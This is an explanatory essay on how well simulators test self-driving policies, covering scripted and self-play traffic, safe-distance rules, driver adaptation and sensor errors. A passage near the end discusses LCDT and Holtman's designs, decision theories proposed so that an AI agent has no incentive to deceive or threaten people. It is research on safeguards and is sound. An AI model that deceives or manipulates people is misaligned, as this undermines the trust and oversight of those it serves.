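The length of the test also matters. Suppose the tested car departs from the recording, and a real driver nearby would react one second later by braking at 4 metres per second squared. The replayed car does not react, so its position is wrong by 12 centimetres after 1.25 seconds, 8 metres after 3 seconds and 18 metres after 4. A script is therefore nearly exact for about the first second, but can soon be wrong by several car lengths. NAVSIM's scenes last four seconds and Waymax's about eight.

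### Learning to drive in a world on rails

Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, based their training method on scripted traffic. They assumed that nothing the car does affects anyone else, but conceded that this assumption "clearly does not hold" either in a simulator or on the road.

The assumption makes the calculation far smaller. The method splits the state into the car and everything else, which it takes from a recording. For the car, Chen and colleagues fitted a bicycle model to 2,400 frames of random driving. They could then work out how good any position would be for the car at any recorded moment, including positions where it had never been.

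Let *c* be the car's position, heading and speed, *u* an action, *f*(*c*, *u*) the car's next state according to the bicycle model, *r*ₜ the reward at moment *t* and *g* the discount. The value of being in *c* at that moment is

*V*ₜ(*c*) = the largest value, over all actions *u*, of *r*ₜ(*c*, *u*) + *g* *V*ₜ₊₁(*f*(*c*, *u*)).

This is a value in the reinforcement-learning sense. The calculation fills in a table of these values, starting at the last moment and working backwards. At each moment, the table covers 96 × 96 positions, four speeds and five headings, which makes 184,320 combinations, with 28 possible actions in each. If the traffic reacted, every action could lead to a different arrangement of the other cars, and the table would need entries for every arrangement.

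The last step, *distillation*, transfers the results to a policy that can drive without the recording. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to favor the actions with the highest values, given the camera image from each moment. The finished policy receives only images, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left".

It scored 31.4 out of 100 on CARLA's public leaderboard, 25% more than the previous leader, with a fortieth of the training data. In a second benchmark, NoCrash, it completed 96% of dense-traffic trials in the town where it had trained, 74% in a new town, and 66% in a new town with new weather.

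CARLA's cars react to the tested car, so a policy trained with scripted traffic coped to some extent with unscripted traffic. This is good evidence for using scripts in training but little evidence for using them in tests, because Chen and colleagues did not also test the policy with scripted traffic and compare the results.

They also report that their policy did much better than Dreamer, which was trained with a full model of the world. But when they gave Dreamer the rails assumption too, its success rate at driving straight in the training town rose only from 37% to 44%, and it still failed every turn. Most of the difference must have come from other parts of their method.

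Two features of the method probably made the false assumption less harmful. Its reward favours braking near other road users, which encourages the policy to keep its distance. The method also looks only 1.25 seconds ahead, and in that time the driver in the earlier calculation moves just 12 centimetres away from the script.

In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Huang analysed the policy's failures and found that the short horizon had drawbacks. At junctions, the policy sometimes drove into the path of fast cross-traffic, perhaps because the traffic was still too far away to affect a plan covering only 1.25 seconds. It also ran lights that were about to turn red. Huang tried a horizon of 3 seconds, but by then the driver in the calculation is 8 metres from the script, so a planner that looks further ahead needs better simulated traffic.

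Other failures had simpler causes that did not depend on whether other drivers react. Of 140 runs, 43 ended because the car left its route, for example by taking a motorway exit when it should have gone straight. The car also scraped cars in the next lane because it had no rear camera. In some training examples with a red light, the calculated values gave almost no credit for braking.

Huang also found that scripted events could distort the score. Some of the leaderboard's traffic starts moving only when the tested car reaches a certain point. At one junction, two versions of the policy made the same mistake of stopping at a green light, but only one was penalised. It stayed there until it ran out of time. The other crept forward far enough to set off a stream of cross-traffic, then followed those cars across the junction and finished the route.

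### The objection that simulated people need testing too

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye argue that better simulated drivers would not solve the problem. A test of driving decisions has to include other people's responses, so the simulator would have to reproduce human driving, including its recklessness, and someone would have to check that it did. In one place they say this check is as hard as validating the driving policy itself, and in another that it is even harder than building a safe car.

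Their argument starts with a simulator that predicts one policy's accident probability to within one in a billion. The developer then updates the policy. Once in 100 million times, the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old version never did this, so nobody had reason to check how simulated drivers respond to it.

The example shows that a simulator is adequate only for particular policies, which is the point value equivalence makes in general terms. It does not show that checking a simulator is harder than building a safe car, because it doesn't compare the two tasks. It also relies on extremely rare events. A developer comparing how much room two policies leave when merging does not need nearly as accurate a simulator.

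Road testing has the same difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours and want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and changing one line of the planning software would mean starting again. They conclude that statistics alone cannot show that the cars are this safe, and propose a set of rules from which safety can be proved.

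### A safe distance that needs no script

The proposal, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, formalises five rules of careful driving, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. The basic formula gives the distance that a car must keep from the one in front:

*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*), or zero if this is negative.

The rear car has speed *v* and the front car speed *u*. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as *B*, while the rear car takes a time *ρ* to respond, accelerates at *a* during that time and then brakes at only *b*. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

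Suppose both cars are travelling at 12 metres per second, *ρ* is 1 second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 7 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 27 metres. The car behind in the cyclist example was 20 metres back, which is too close by this standard. If the front car never braked harder than 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance would be 19.5 metres, and 20 would be just enough.

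A short proof shows that this distance prevents collisions. Under worst-case braking, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, and *d* leaves enough room in both cases. If the gap falls below *d*, the rear car has to start braking within *ρ* and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Because it was at a safe distance when the danger began, it stops in time. The same reasoning applies to every later dangerous moment in the drive.

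This lets the tester use replayed traffic without modelling the driver in front. At every step, the simulator can compare the actual gap with the safe distance *d*. A policy that always keeps at least this distance would have avoided hitting the car in front however that car braked, up to *B*, so it satisfies the tolerance condition for this danger even if nobody in the recording braked.

The result holds only if the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *B* and the rear car can brake at *b*, which a wet road may prevent. A larger *B* covers more cases but requires longer gaps. If *B* is infinite, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the safe distance in the example rises to 37.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because these values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

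The rules also don't guarantee complete safety. They are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, but a car boxed in on a motorway can't avoid a collision if a neighbouring car swerves into it. The odd manoeuvre that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite against simulators is also a problem for their own proposal, because a confused driver might brake harder than *B* or swerve. The self-driving car's passengers could then be in a crash even if the car was not responsible for it.

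### Traffic that learns by driving against itself

In *self-play*, a program learns by competing or cooperating with copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs have done. In a driving simulator, every car then reacts to the others, and nobody has to write a script or record a human driver. Two studies from 2025 tested the limits of this approach.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's simulator GIGAFLOW. One neural network controls up to 150 road users at once on eight maps with a total of 136 km of road. The road users differ in how much weight they give to reaching their destination, avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and other goals. Some are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. No road user knows the others' weights or destinations, so the network has to learn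 to drive without knowing what others intend.

Training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors, and the simulated cars covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. The policy was trained without any data from human driving. Without further training, it beat the best specialised policies on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, where the other road users behave quite differently from the copies of itself it trained with.

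Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then looked at what had gone wrong in the tests.

| Benchmark | Other road users | Failures | The developers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Rule-based cars, with events triggered by the tested car | Infractions of all kinds | 33% gridlock caused by the traffic; 20% pedestrians or cyclists who dart out and do not react; 16% unreliable checks of stop signs and red lights |
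| nuPlan | Cars that use the intelligent driver model and follow the lane centre | 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes | 9 faulty starting positions or sensor noise; 4 pedestrians who do not react; 2 other vehicles breaking traffic-light rules |
| Waymax | Cars that use the intelligent driver model and follow recorded paths | 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes | 55.6% unavoidable behaviour by other cars, such as swerving into the tested car; 41.7% scenes that start with a collision; 2.7% avoidable |

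On Waymax, the policy collided in 0.42% of scenes. If the explanations for these collisions are right, the policy was at fault in only five, or about one in 8,800 scenes. The reported collision rate would then be 37 times the rate of avoidable collisions, mostly because of how the test places and moves other road users.

The developers were judging their own policy, and they examined only the collisions. That can uncover false failures but not false passes, which involve no collision. Nobody checked how many of the other 43,910 scenes went well because a car on a recorded path happened to leave a gap, or because the formula made a car brake faster than a person could. A fairer count would run the same policy through each scene with several kinds of traffic and include every verdict that changes, whether from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

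In GIGAFLOW's own simulator, a GIGAFLOW car drives more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km between police-reported crashes for American drivers. The test had less random disturbance than training, and every road user was a copy of the same policy, set to put safety first. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that all their work took place in simulation and that claims about real roads would need further steps.

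In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) wanted to produce better traffic for testing other policies. They trained a small network for about a day on one graphics processor, using street layouts, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings. In 10,000 new scenes, 99.8% of the cars reached their destination, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road.

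Those averages make the policy look better than it is, because many of the cars start beside their destination and only have to stay there. Without those cars, the collision rate is 1.8%. A car crashes about once every 30 minutes of driving, and something goes wrong for at least one car in almost 9% of scenes. The simulation also left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. A tester using this traffic would still have to separate the crashes caused by the tested car from those caused by the cars around it.

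### Who gives way to whom

Copies of the same policy can develop habits that work well with each other but badly with people. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) report a clear example in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope eventually to use them on a real car.

One test used 63 scenes in which two cars controlled by the same policy would collide unless one gave way. One car was on a main road and the other was on a side road, behind a yield line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the yield lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one scene, so the policy seems to have ignored them. Its training had never rewarded it for yielding at these lines.

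A policy with this habit gets a perfect safety record in self-play, but on a street in Tartu it might pull out of a side road in front of a driver who has priority and doesn't intend to slow down. CARLA's traffic, which doesn't share the policy's habits, gave some indication of the risk. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 recordings of a car failing to stop properly at a stop sign. Most were harmless, but in 14% the car did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

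The policy's behaviour suited this simulator's scripted pedestrians. When a pedestrian walked over a crossing along a fixed path, the car stopped in 14% of scenes, passed in front of the pedestrian in 15% and passed behind in the remaining 71%. Passing close behind these pedestrians was safe because they never hesitated, dropped a bag or turned back, as a real pedestrian might.

Sisask and colleagues' policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes, where GIGAFLOW had scored between 92 and 99. Their networks were a tenth of the size and trained on much less driving, so GIGAFLOW may not have the same bad habits. Still, the comparison shows that self-play alone doesn't guarantee that a policy will follow human conventions.

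Their results on Waymax also help explain when scripted tests are useful. The better of their two policies collided in 2.2% of scenes. Of the 56 failures they examined, 20% occurred because a vehicle appeared in front of or inside the tested car, but in most of the others the policy drove badly, for instance by leaving too little room when passing. A crude test can expose the frequent mistakes of a weak policy. As the policy improves, the test's own errors cause a growing share of the recorded failures, and in GIGAFLOW's case they caused almost all of them.

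Other researchers have tried to make self-play traffic more human. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies that only maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people, and adds a reward for resembling a model of human driving. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different ways of moving. In GIGAFLOW they all move according to the same bicycle model, so a pedestrian cannot step sideways. *TerraZero* (2026) also objects to GIGAFLOW's uniform road users, and to its reliance on synthetic maps.

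The journalist Timothy B. Lee raises a broader doubt in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. Winning a simulated game of chess is the same as winning a real one, because the board and the rules are the same, but a program that masters a simulated street has solved a different and probably easier problem than driving on a real one. An accurate simulation of a police officer directing traffic, he argues, would have to include the officer's brain as well as the body. Lee accepts that simulators help, and he attributes the quality of Waymo's to the company's tens of millions of miles of real driving, but he doubts that practice in an imperfect copy of the world can take software far beyond human ability.

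GIGAFLOW weakens this argument a little, because its policy did well in scenes taken from real streets even though it had not learned from any human driver. But the other cars in those scenes were controlled by formulas that followed recorded paths, so they couldn't show how a human would react to the policy. The Tartu experiment fits Lee's description closely, because its cars had learned to coordinate with one another.

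His argument is weaker as an objection to testing. A test that doesn't simulate the officer's brain can still show that a car stops whenever a person is standing in its path, though testing whether the car responds correctly to a wave of the hand requires something much closer to a real officer.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses a different gap, between simulated and real camera images. It reports that driving skills learned by self-play carried over to real-world observations after a light adjustment of the vision system. That is progress on what the policy sees, but it leaves open whether real people on the road respond as the simulated ones did.

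### What a realism score measures

If a test depends on how other drivers react, its developers need a way to tell whether the simulated drivers are realistic. The best-known attempt to measure this is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Entrants' models simulate the traffic in recorded scenes several times, and the challenge counts events such as collisions and departures from the road. The score reflects how closely the spread of simulated behaviour matches the recordings.

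Simulated traffic can score highly and still be unfit for a safety test. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that in the two best entries in 2024, simulated cars collided in 5–6% of scenes and left the road in 6–12%, although the recorded drivers hardly ever did either. A model can match ordinary speeds and distances very well but produce far too many crashes, and those crashes matter most to a developer looking for rare failures.

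GIGAFLOW had never seen human driving, yet it scored 0.62, higher than several models that had learned by imitation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues take this as a sign of realistic behaviour, and in ordinary traffic it may be. But the score combines many measurements, so a habit like the one in Tartu, where the wrong car gives way without a collision, might lower it only slightly.

The deeper limitation is that each recording shows only how people responded to what the cars around them actually did. If the recorded car waited at a junction, nobody knows whether the next driver would have braked, sounded the horn or accelerated to close the gap if it had pulled out. A simulated driver can match the recording perfectly and still respond wrongly to a car that pulls out. Developers can look for recordings of similar moments in which a driver did pull out, but the more unusual the policy's behaviour,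 the fewer they will find.

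## Drivers and pedestrians who adapt to the policy

A simulation test can miss gradual changes in how real people drive, even if its simulated drivers respond correctly every time the tested car brakes or pulls out. Those simulated drivers are *reacting* to what the car is doing now. Real drivers can also *adapt*, which means changing a habit because of what the car usually does. For example, a driver who has learned that self-driving cars give way may cut in front of one before it has done anything.

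Reactive traffic responds to what the car does, but its habits don't change, because developers fix them when they build the simulator, often from recordings of people who had never encountered the policy under test. In self-play, the other cars' habits do change along with the policy, but not necessarily as people's would.

### Five seconds at every merge

Suppose a self-driving car always yields when another driver cuts in at a merge, which delays it by 5 seconds. The simulated drivers cut in at 10% of merges, as real drivers did before they knew the car, so the average delay is 0.5 seconds per merge. Once real drivers learn that the car yields, they cut in at 80% of merges, and the average delay rises to 4 seconds. On a trip with 15 merges, the total delay grows from 7.5 seconds to a minute.

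The simulator modeled every encounter accurately. The other driver cut in at a realistic speed and distance, and the tested car slowed as a real one would, losing 5 seconds. But the simulated rate of cut-ins was wrong, so the simulator's result for the policy was wrong too.

The same error can affect safety. If a fixed share of cut-ins end in a crash, eight times as many cut-ins cause eight times as many crashes, and the developer will have certified the car on a crash rate that is far too low.

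The error can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second policy holds its position when someone tries to cut in. Each standoff causes an 8-second delay, but drivers who know this car try to cut in at only 10% of merges. The simulator uses 10% for both policies, so it predicts an average delay per merge of 0.5 seconds for the yielding car and 0.8 seconds for the firm one. On the road, the average delays are 4 seconds for the yielding car and 0.8 seconds for the firm one.

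A road trial might not reveal the problem either. If the developer tests twenty cars in a large city, most drivers will never learn how the cars behave, and the developer will also measure a cut-in rate near 10% in the trial. The rate rises only after thousands of the cars are on the road.

The simulator leaves out the car's reputation. Reputation changes what happens next even when the present situation and the car's action stay the same, so leaving it out does not meet the first of the three conditions for a harmless omission. A developer can correct the simulator by measuring how often people cut in on cars that already use the policy, but the correction may be wrong for the next version of the software.

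### Outcomes that depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the problem. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, the next state and the reward depend on the policy *π* as well as the current state and action, so the standard function *p*(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*) becomes *p*(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*, *π*). Two cars that take the same action in the same situation can then get different results because they usually behave differently.

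The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. Someone who can predict your policy has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expects you to take it alone, and left it empty if he expects you to take both.

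Bell and colleagues use smaller numbers. If a policy takes only the opaque box with probability *q*, that action pays 10*q* on average, and taking both boxes pays 5 + 10*q*. Taking both is better by 5 whatever *q* is. But the policy as a whole earns

*q* × 10*q* + (1 − *q*)(5 + 10*q*) = 5 + 5*q*,

so the best policy is always to take only the opaque box.

The merge works the same way. Once someone has cut in, the car loses 5 seconds by yielding and 8 by holding firm, so yielding is the better action in every encounter. Yet the firm policy loses less time overall, because drivers cut in on it less often. These numbers leave out crashes. A standoff is more dangerous than yielding, so the car that yields could still score better if the score included a realistic crash penalty.

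A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it prescribes is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. Always yielding is ratifiable, but holding firm is not, because each time someone cuts in, yielding would save the car 3 seconds.

During training, a value-based learner estimates the value of each action in each state and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. If another action were better under that policy, the learner would eventually discover this and switch to it.

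A value-based learner could therefore practise on real roads, among drivers who had fully adapted to it, and still learn to yield at every merge. More realistic traffic would not solve the problem, because the learner compares individual actions while the drivers respond to its overall policy. This result assumes that the learner keeps trying every action. A learner that stops experimenting could keep the firm policy, because it would never discover that yielding saves time in a single encounter.

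Some learners never settle. In a problem called Death in Damascus, you choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict your policy, goes where he expects you to be. The only ratifiable policy, meaning one that is still optimal once Death has predicted it, is to choose each city half the time. One common kind of learner almost always takes the action it rates highest and only occasionally explores, so it cannot settle on even odds. Another kind shifts its probabilities gradually. In experiments on an asymmetric version of the problem, it reliably found the right mixture if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which even this kind almost surely never settles.

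Ratifiability may also help explain why cars in Tartu gave way to traffic from side roads. When an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing alone. Bell and colleagues give an example in which both players get 2 points if they choose *a*, 1 point if they choose *b*, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, although it gives each player half as many points as always choosing *a*. The habit in Tartu may be a similar convention, which persists because no driver gains by changing alone.

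Bell and colleagues think that most real situations are only partly Newcomblike. Most of what surrounds an automated car responds only to its actions. For instance, the car's reputation does not affect its stopping distance on ice. Bell and colleagues also studied only simple value-based learners, and left for later work methods that adjust the policy directly.

A developer can therefore keep most of a simulator unchanged and vary only the few habits that might change as drivers adapt, such as how often they cut in and how small a gap they accept. The developer may not need to forecast these habits exactly. In the merge example, the yielding car loses less time than the firm one only if drivers cut in on it at fewer than 16% of merges, so the developer only needs to know whether the rate will be above or below 16% after drivers adapt.

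### How people drive around automated cars

Field evidence suggests that people treat automated cars differently, but it is hard to interpret. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 nine-second recordings from Waymo's cars and found 706 cases of drivers cutting in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 of drivers cutting in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo car and 9.57 metres for the others. Among cases at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

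Drivers who cut in front of Waymo's cars may be exploiting the cars' caution, or they may trust them to brake. But Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that Waymo's cars also leave more room when following, which may create the openings. Gaps of less than 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo cars, at 9.1% of cut-ins compared with 14.4%.

Two details in the results are also reasons for caution. The car cutting in was typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car, so the gap between them was growing, although Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the speed difference as a sign of exploitation. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, just above the 0.5-second minimum their software accepted, so some events may not have been ordinary lane changes.

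The dataset is another source of doubt. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that driving in independently collected recordings fell outside the range of behaviour in Waymo's dataset. Two 2022 analyses of Waymo recordings, both cited in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025), disagree about how closely people follow automated cars. One found that they follow them more closely than human-driven cars, and the other found that they stay further back.

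It is hard to tell from recordings how much people are reacting to a car's reputation and how much to the way it drives. An experiment can separate the two by changing only what people believe about the car. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes such an experiment, held on a quiet road in the Netherlands with 18 men in their own cars. The men repeatedly met a Toyota Prius, always driven by the same professional. In some runs, the Prius carried a fake laser sensor and a sticker that read "Self-driving".

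As the Prius approached at 40 km/h, each waiting participant lowered his hand at the last moment he thought he could safely pull out. The men accepted significantly smaller gaps when the car appeared to be self-driving. About half of them then read that the car drove very safely, and their average gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. After overtaking, participants who had read this moved back in 1.3 seconds ahead of the car, compared with 1.7 seconds in the runs without information.

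The disguise made no significant difference to how closely the men followed the Prius. Soni and colleagues suggest that a driver who pulls in ahead of an automated car relies on the car to keep a safe distance, while a driver who follows it has to keep the distance himself. The experiment has clear limits, since all the participants were men, most worked in science or technology, and they signalled when they would pull out instead of actually pulling out.

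Other experiments found no such effect. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024), in *In the driver's mind*, had 30 people in a driving simulator decide whether to overtake with a car coming towards them. In half the trials, an experimenter at a second steering wheel pretended to drive the oncoming car, although a program controlled it in every trial. Across 3,438 decisions, the participants as a group were no more willing to overtake when they thought the oncoming car was automated. But individuals differed substantially, so the average may hide some people who took more risks and others who took fewer.

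Mohammad and colleagues note that participants in earlier experiments that found smaller gaps had been told how automated cars behave. That cannot fully explain the smaller gaps, because the men in the Dutch field test accepted them before reading anything about the car's behaviour. Telling people also doesn't always produce the effect. Unni, Trende and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, told 13 people that automated cars drove defensively and braked faster than human drivers. Under time pressure, these participants did not accept significantly smaller gaps when turning in front of automated cars, although an earlier experiment by Trende and colleagues had found that people accepted more gaps in front of such cars. With so few participants, the disagreement could be due to chance.

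Reddy and colleagues came closer to measuring how people adapt to a particular way of driving, using data from 114 people who drove in a simulator among human-driven and automated cars. Some participants met cautious automated cars that followed 3.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and others met less cautious ones that followed at 1.5 seconds. When people could recognise the automated cars, they were bolder around the cautious ones, accepting the smallest gaps in front of them, and more careful around the less cautious ones, demanding the largest gaps.

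They then put these habits into a traffic simulation of a T-junction. In one condition, recognisable, less cautious automated cars made up 75% of the main-road traffic. The median delay for drivers waiting on the side road was about 95 seconds without adaptation and 167 seconds with it, because the adapted drivers let more gaps go by. In six of the nine conditions, adding adaptation changed the median delay by less than 10%. The large errors therefore came from drivers becoming more careful, the opposite of what happens in the merge example. Reddy and colleagues measured each person's behaviour on a single day and assumed it would stay the same however common automated cars became, so their simulation leaves out any later adaptation.

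The evidence on pedestrians is also mixed. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) cites three real-world experiments with cars that only appeared to drive themselves. In one, people felt less comfortable crossing in front of such a car than in front of an ordinary one. In the other two, people crossed in much the same way in front of either kind of car. The researchers kept the cars slow for safety, so the results may not apply to faster streets. Unni and colleagues also cite Millard-Ball (2018) as showing that pedestrians take advantage of cars that always yield, but according to Alhuraish and colleagues, that claim is a prediction from game theory.

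None of these experiments followed people for the months or years in which habits might form. Soni and colleagues did see a hint of learning among the men who followed the apparently self-driving car before overtaking it, because the distance they left when moving back in shrank over successive encounters. But no change measured in these studies was as large as the rise from 10% to 80% in the merge example.

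### A planner that assumes nobody reacts

The car's own software may also contain a wrong assumption about other people. A *planner*, the part of a policy that compares possible actions by predicting their results, can be built on the assumption that everyone else will behave the same way whatever the car does. The training method based on a world on rails relied on this assumption.

Some AI safety researchers have proposed a similar assumption as a safeguard. LCDT, a decision theory proposed on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, has an agent treat other agents' decisions as unaffected by its own. The agent may predict fairly well what a person will do, but it uses the same prediction for every option it compares. It therefore has no reason to deceive or threaten the person, because in its model neither would change what the person decides.

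Such a planner never relies on the danger of a crash to make another driver brake. Suppose the self-driving car could pull out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. The other driver would probably slow down, but the planner assumes that she won't, so it predicts a collision and waits.

In the discussion of LCDT, one critic argued that the agent's model of the world would be incoherent. Suppose the agent expects a person to move a kite left or right, and then considers burning the kite. In the model, the person's decision cannot change, but there is no longer a kite to move. Holtman, whose bridge example appeared earlier, replied that the model would still produce a prediction, in which the person goes through the motions of flying an invisible kite. The prediction is strange, but the agent can still calculate a score from it.

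He accepted that strange predictions can lead to bad or even dangerous actions, especially when they take the model far outside its training data. But he argued that a deliberately wrong world model can also suppress dangerous incentives while leaving the agent good at its job. In his designs, the agent plans as though its computer were running different software, while the physical world around the computer stays the same. He considered this more coherent than LCDT, because a computer really could run different software.

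The main drawback of LCDT is that it rules out useful plans as well as harmful ones. An LCDT agent treats even its own later decisions as though another agent were making them, so it struggles with plans that take several steps. A car might not change lanes now for an exit a kilometre ahead, because in its model the lane change does not affect its later decision to take the exit. It would also have little reason to use its indicators, since a signal is useful only if it can change what other drivers do. Holtman agreed that LCDT would severely impair planning in typical reinforcement-learning problems. One of its supporters was less concerned, because he had in mind using it to simulate people who answer questions by consulting one another.

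The same unrealistic assumption can make a planner safer but be a defect in a test. A planner uses its prediction only to choose an action, and what happens next depends on the real road. If the planner wrongly predicts that a driver won't brake, the car waits and loses a few seconds. In a simulator, the assumption determines what happens next and therefore whether the car passes the test, as in the false failure with the cyclist.

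Assuming that other drivers will keep a steady speed doesn't always make a planner safer. The planner might brake too late for a cyclist because it predicts that the car behind would hit it. It would also fail to account for a driver who speeds up to close a gap. As with a simulator that is harsher than the road, the developer has to check which dangers the assumption exaggerates and which it hides.

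Testing such a planner in scripted traffic is particularly risky. If the planner predicts that other drivers will never respond to the car, scripted traffic will always match that prediction, so the test cannot show that it is wrong. The developer needs traffic that reacts, and also has to consider how drivers will adapt to a car that never forces its way in. They may learn to cut in on it, as they did in the merge example, and a simulator whose drivers have fixed habits would miss that problem.

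## Sensors, rare objects and other things the simulator never shows

A self-driving car can respond only to what its software detects. Simulators such as Waymax skip detection and give the driving policy a correct list of objects. On a real car, the detection software can miss a cyclist, report her too late or put her in the wrong lane.

Even a perfect list contains only what the developers put into the simulated world, which may not include a fallen tree or a police officer directing traffic.

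### Six missed frames

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second when a stationary lorry comes into view 45 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared after a 0.3-second delay, the car needs 34.6 metres to stop. If the simulator lists the lorry immediately, the car stops with 10.4 metres to spare. If the real detection software first reports the lorry 0.6 seconds later, the car travels another 12 metres before braking and hits the lorry at almost 5 metres per second (17 km/h).

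A developer might try to imitate such errors by deleting objects from the list at random. Suppose the real software processes ten frames a second and misses an object in 1% of them. The car in the example can tolerate five missed frames but not six. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the lorry in all six of its first frames is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion, so random deletions will almost never change the result.

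Real misses tend to come in runs, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same. If low sun hides the lorry in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. Suppose the software misses 1% of frames, but always in runs of 20. The lorry then has a 1% chance of coming into view during a run. At 15 of the 20 points in the run where this could happen, at least six missed frames remain. The car therefore crashes in 0.75% of encounters with the lorry, or one in 133. This makes a crash more than seven billion times as likely as before, with the same miss rate per frame.

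A simulator can reproduce such runs using two probabilities. If a detected object has a 1 in 1,980 chance of disappearing at each frame, and a missing object has a 1 in 20 chance of returning, objects are missing 1% of the time and the average run lasts 20 frames. The crash probability is then 0.01 × 0.95⁵, or 0.77%.

This model still treats all objects alike. Software that detects 99 out of 100 lorries in every frame where they appear, but never detects the hundredth because it is lying on its side, also has a 1% miss rate. To reproduce that error, the tester has to know which objects the software fails to recognise.

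### Four ways to test a small car

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* describes an experiment that separated sensor errors from errors in the car's motion. The researchers used a Donkey Car, a small open-source vehicle, on indoor tracks. It had a front camera and a depth sensor with a range of 5 metres. They compared four levels of testing:

- In pure simulation, the car and everything around it were virtual.
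- In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, the physical car carried out the commands, but the driving software received simulated sensor data.
- In *mixed reality*, the physical car used its own sensors, and a program inserted virtual obstacles into their data.
- In the real test, the physical car drove among physical obstacles.

They tested two driving systems. The camera system was a neural network, trained on nearly 180,000 samples from the real car, that turned images directly into driving commands. The depth-sensor system detected obstacles and then planned a path around them. On an easy track, both systems completed every run at all four levels. The results differed on a harder layout, with obstacles on a bend and just after it, and in a second room where the camera system had not been trained.

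| Level of testing | Camera system, bend: failures | Depth-sensor system, bend: failures | Camera system, second room: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 | Not tested |
| Mixed reality | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Real test | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

For the camera system, pure simulation produced false failures at the bend and false passes in the second room. The researchers think the simulated second room lacked the changes in appearance that confused the network in the real one. A developer therefore could not have corrected the simulator's results by assuming it was always too harsh or always too lenient.

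In pure simulation, the car travelled 30% too far at a given throttle setting. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing, which uses the physical car, almost eliminated that error. But the camera system still failed every run at the bend, and its path was 3.55 metres from the real one, compared with 3.25 metres in pure simulation and 0.30 metres in mixed reality. The simulated images had caused the false failures, so a better model of the car's motion would not have prevented them.

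The researchers also gave the depth-sensor system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, as a simulator with an object list does. All eight runs with the physical car then succeeded. The system would therefore have passed a test with an object list, even though it failed half of its real runs without those positions.

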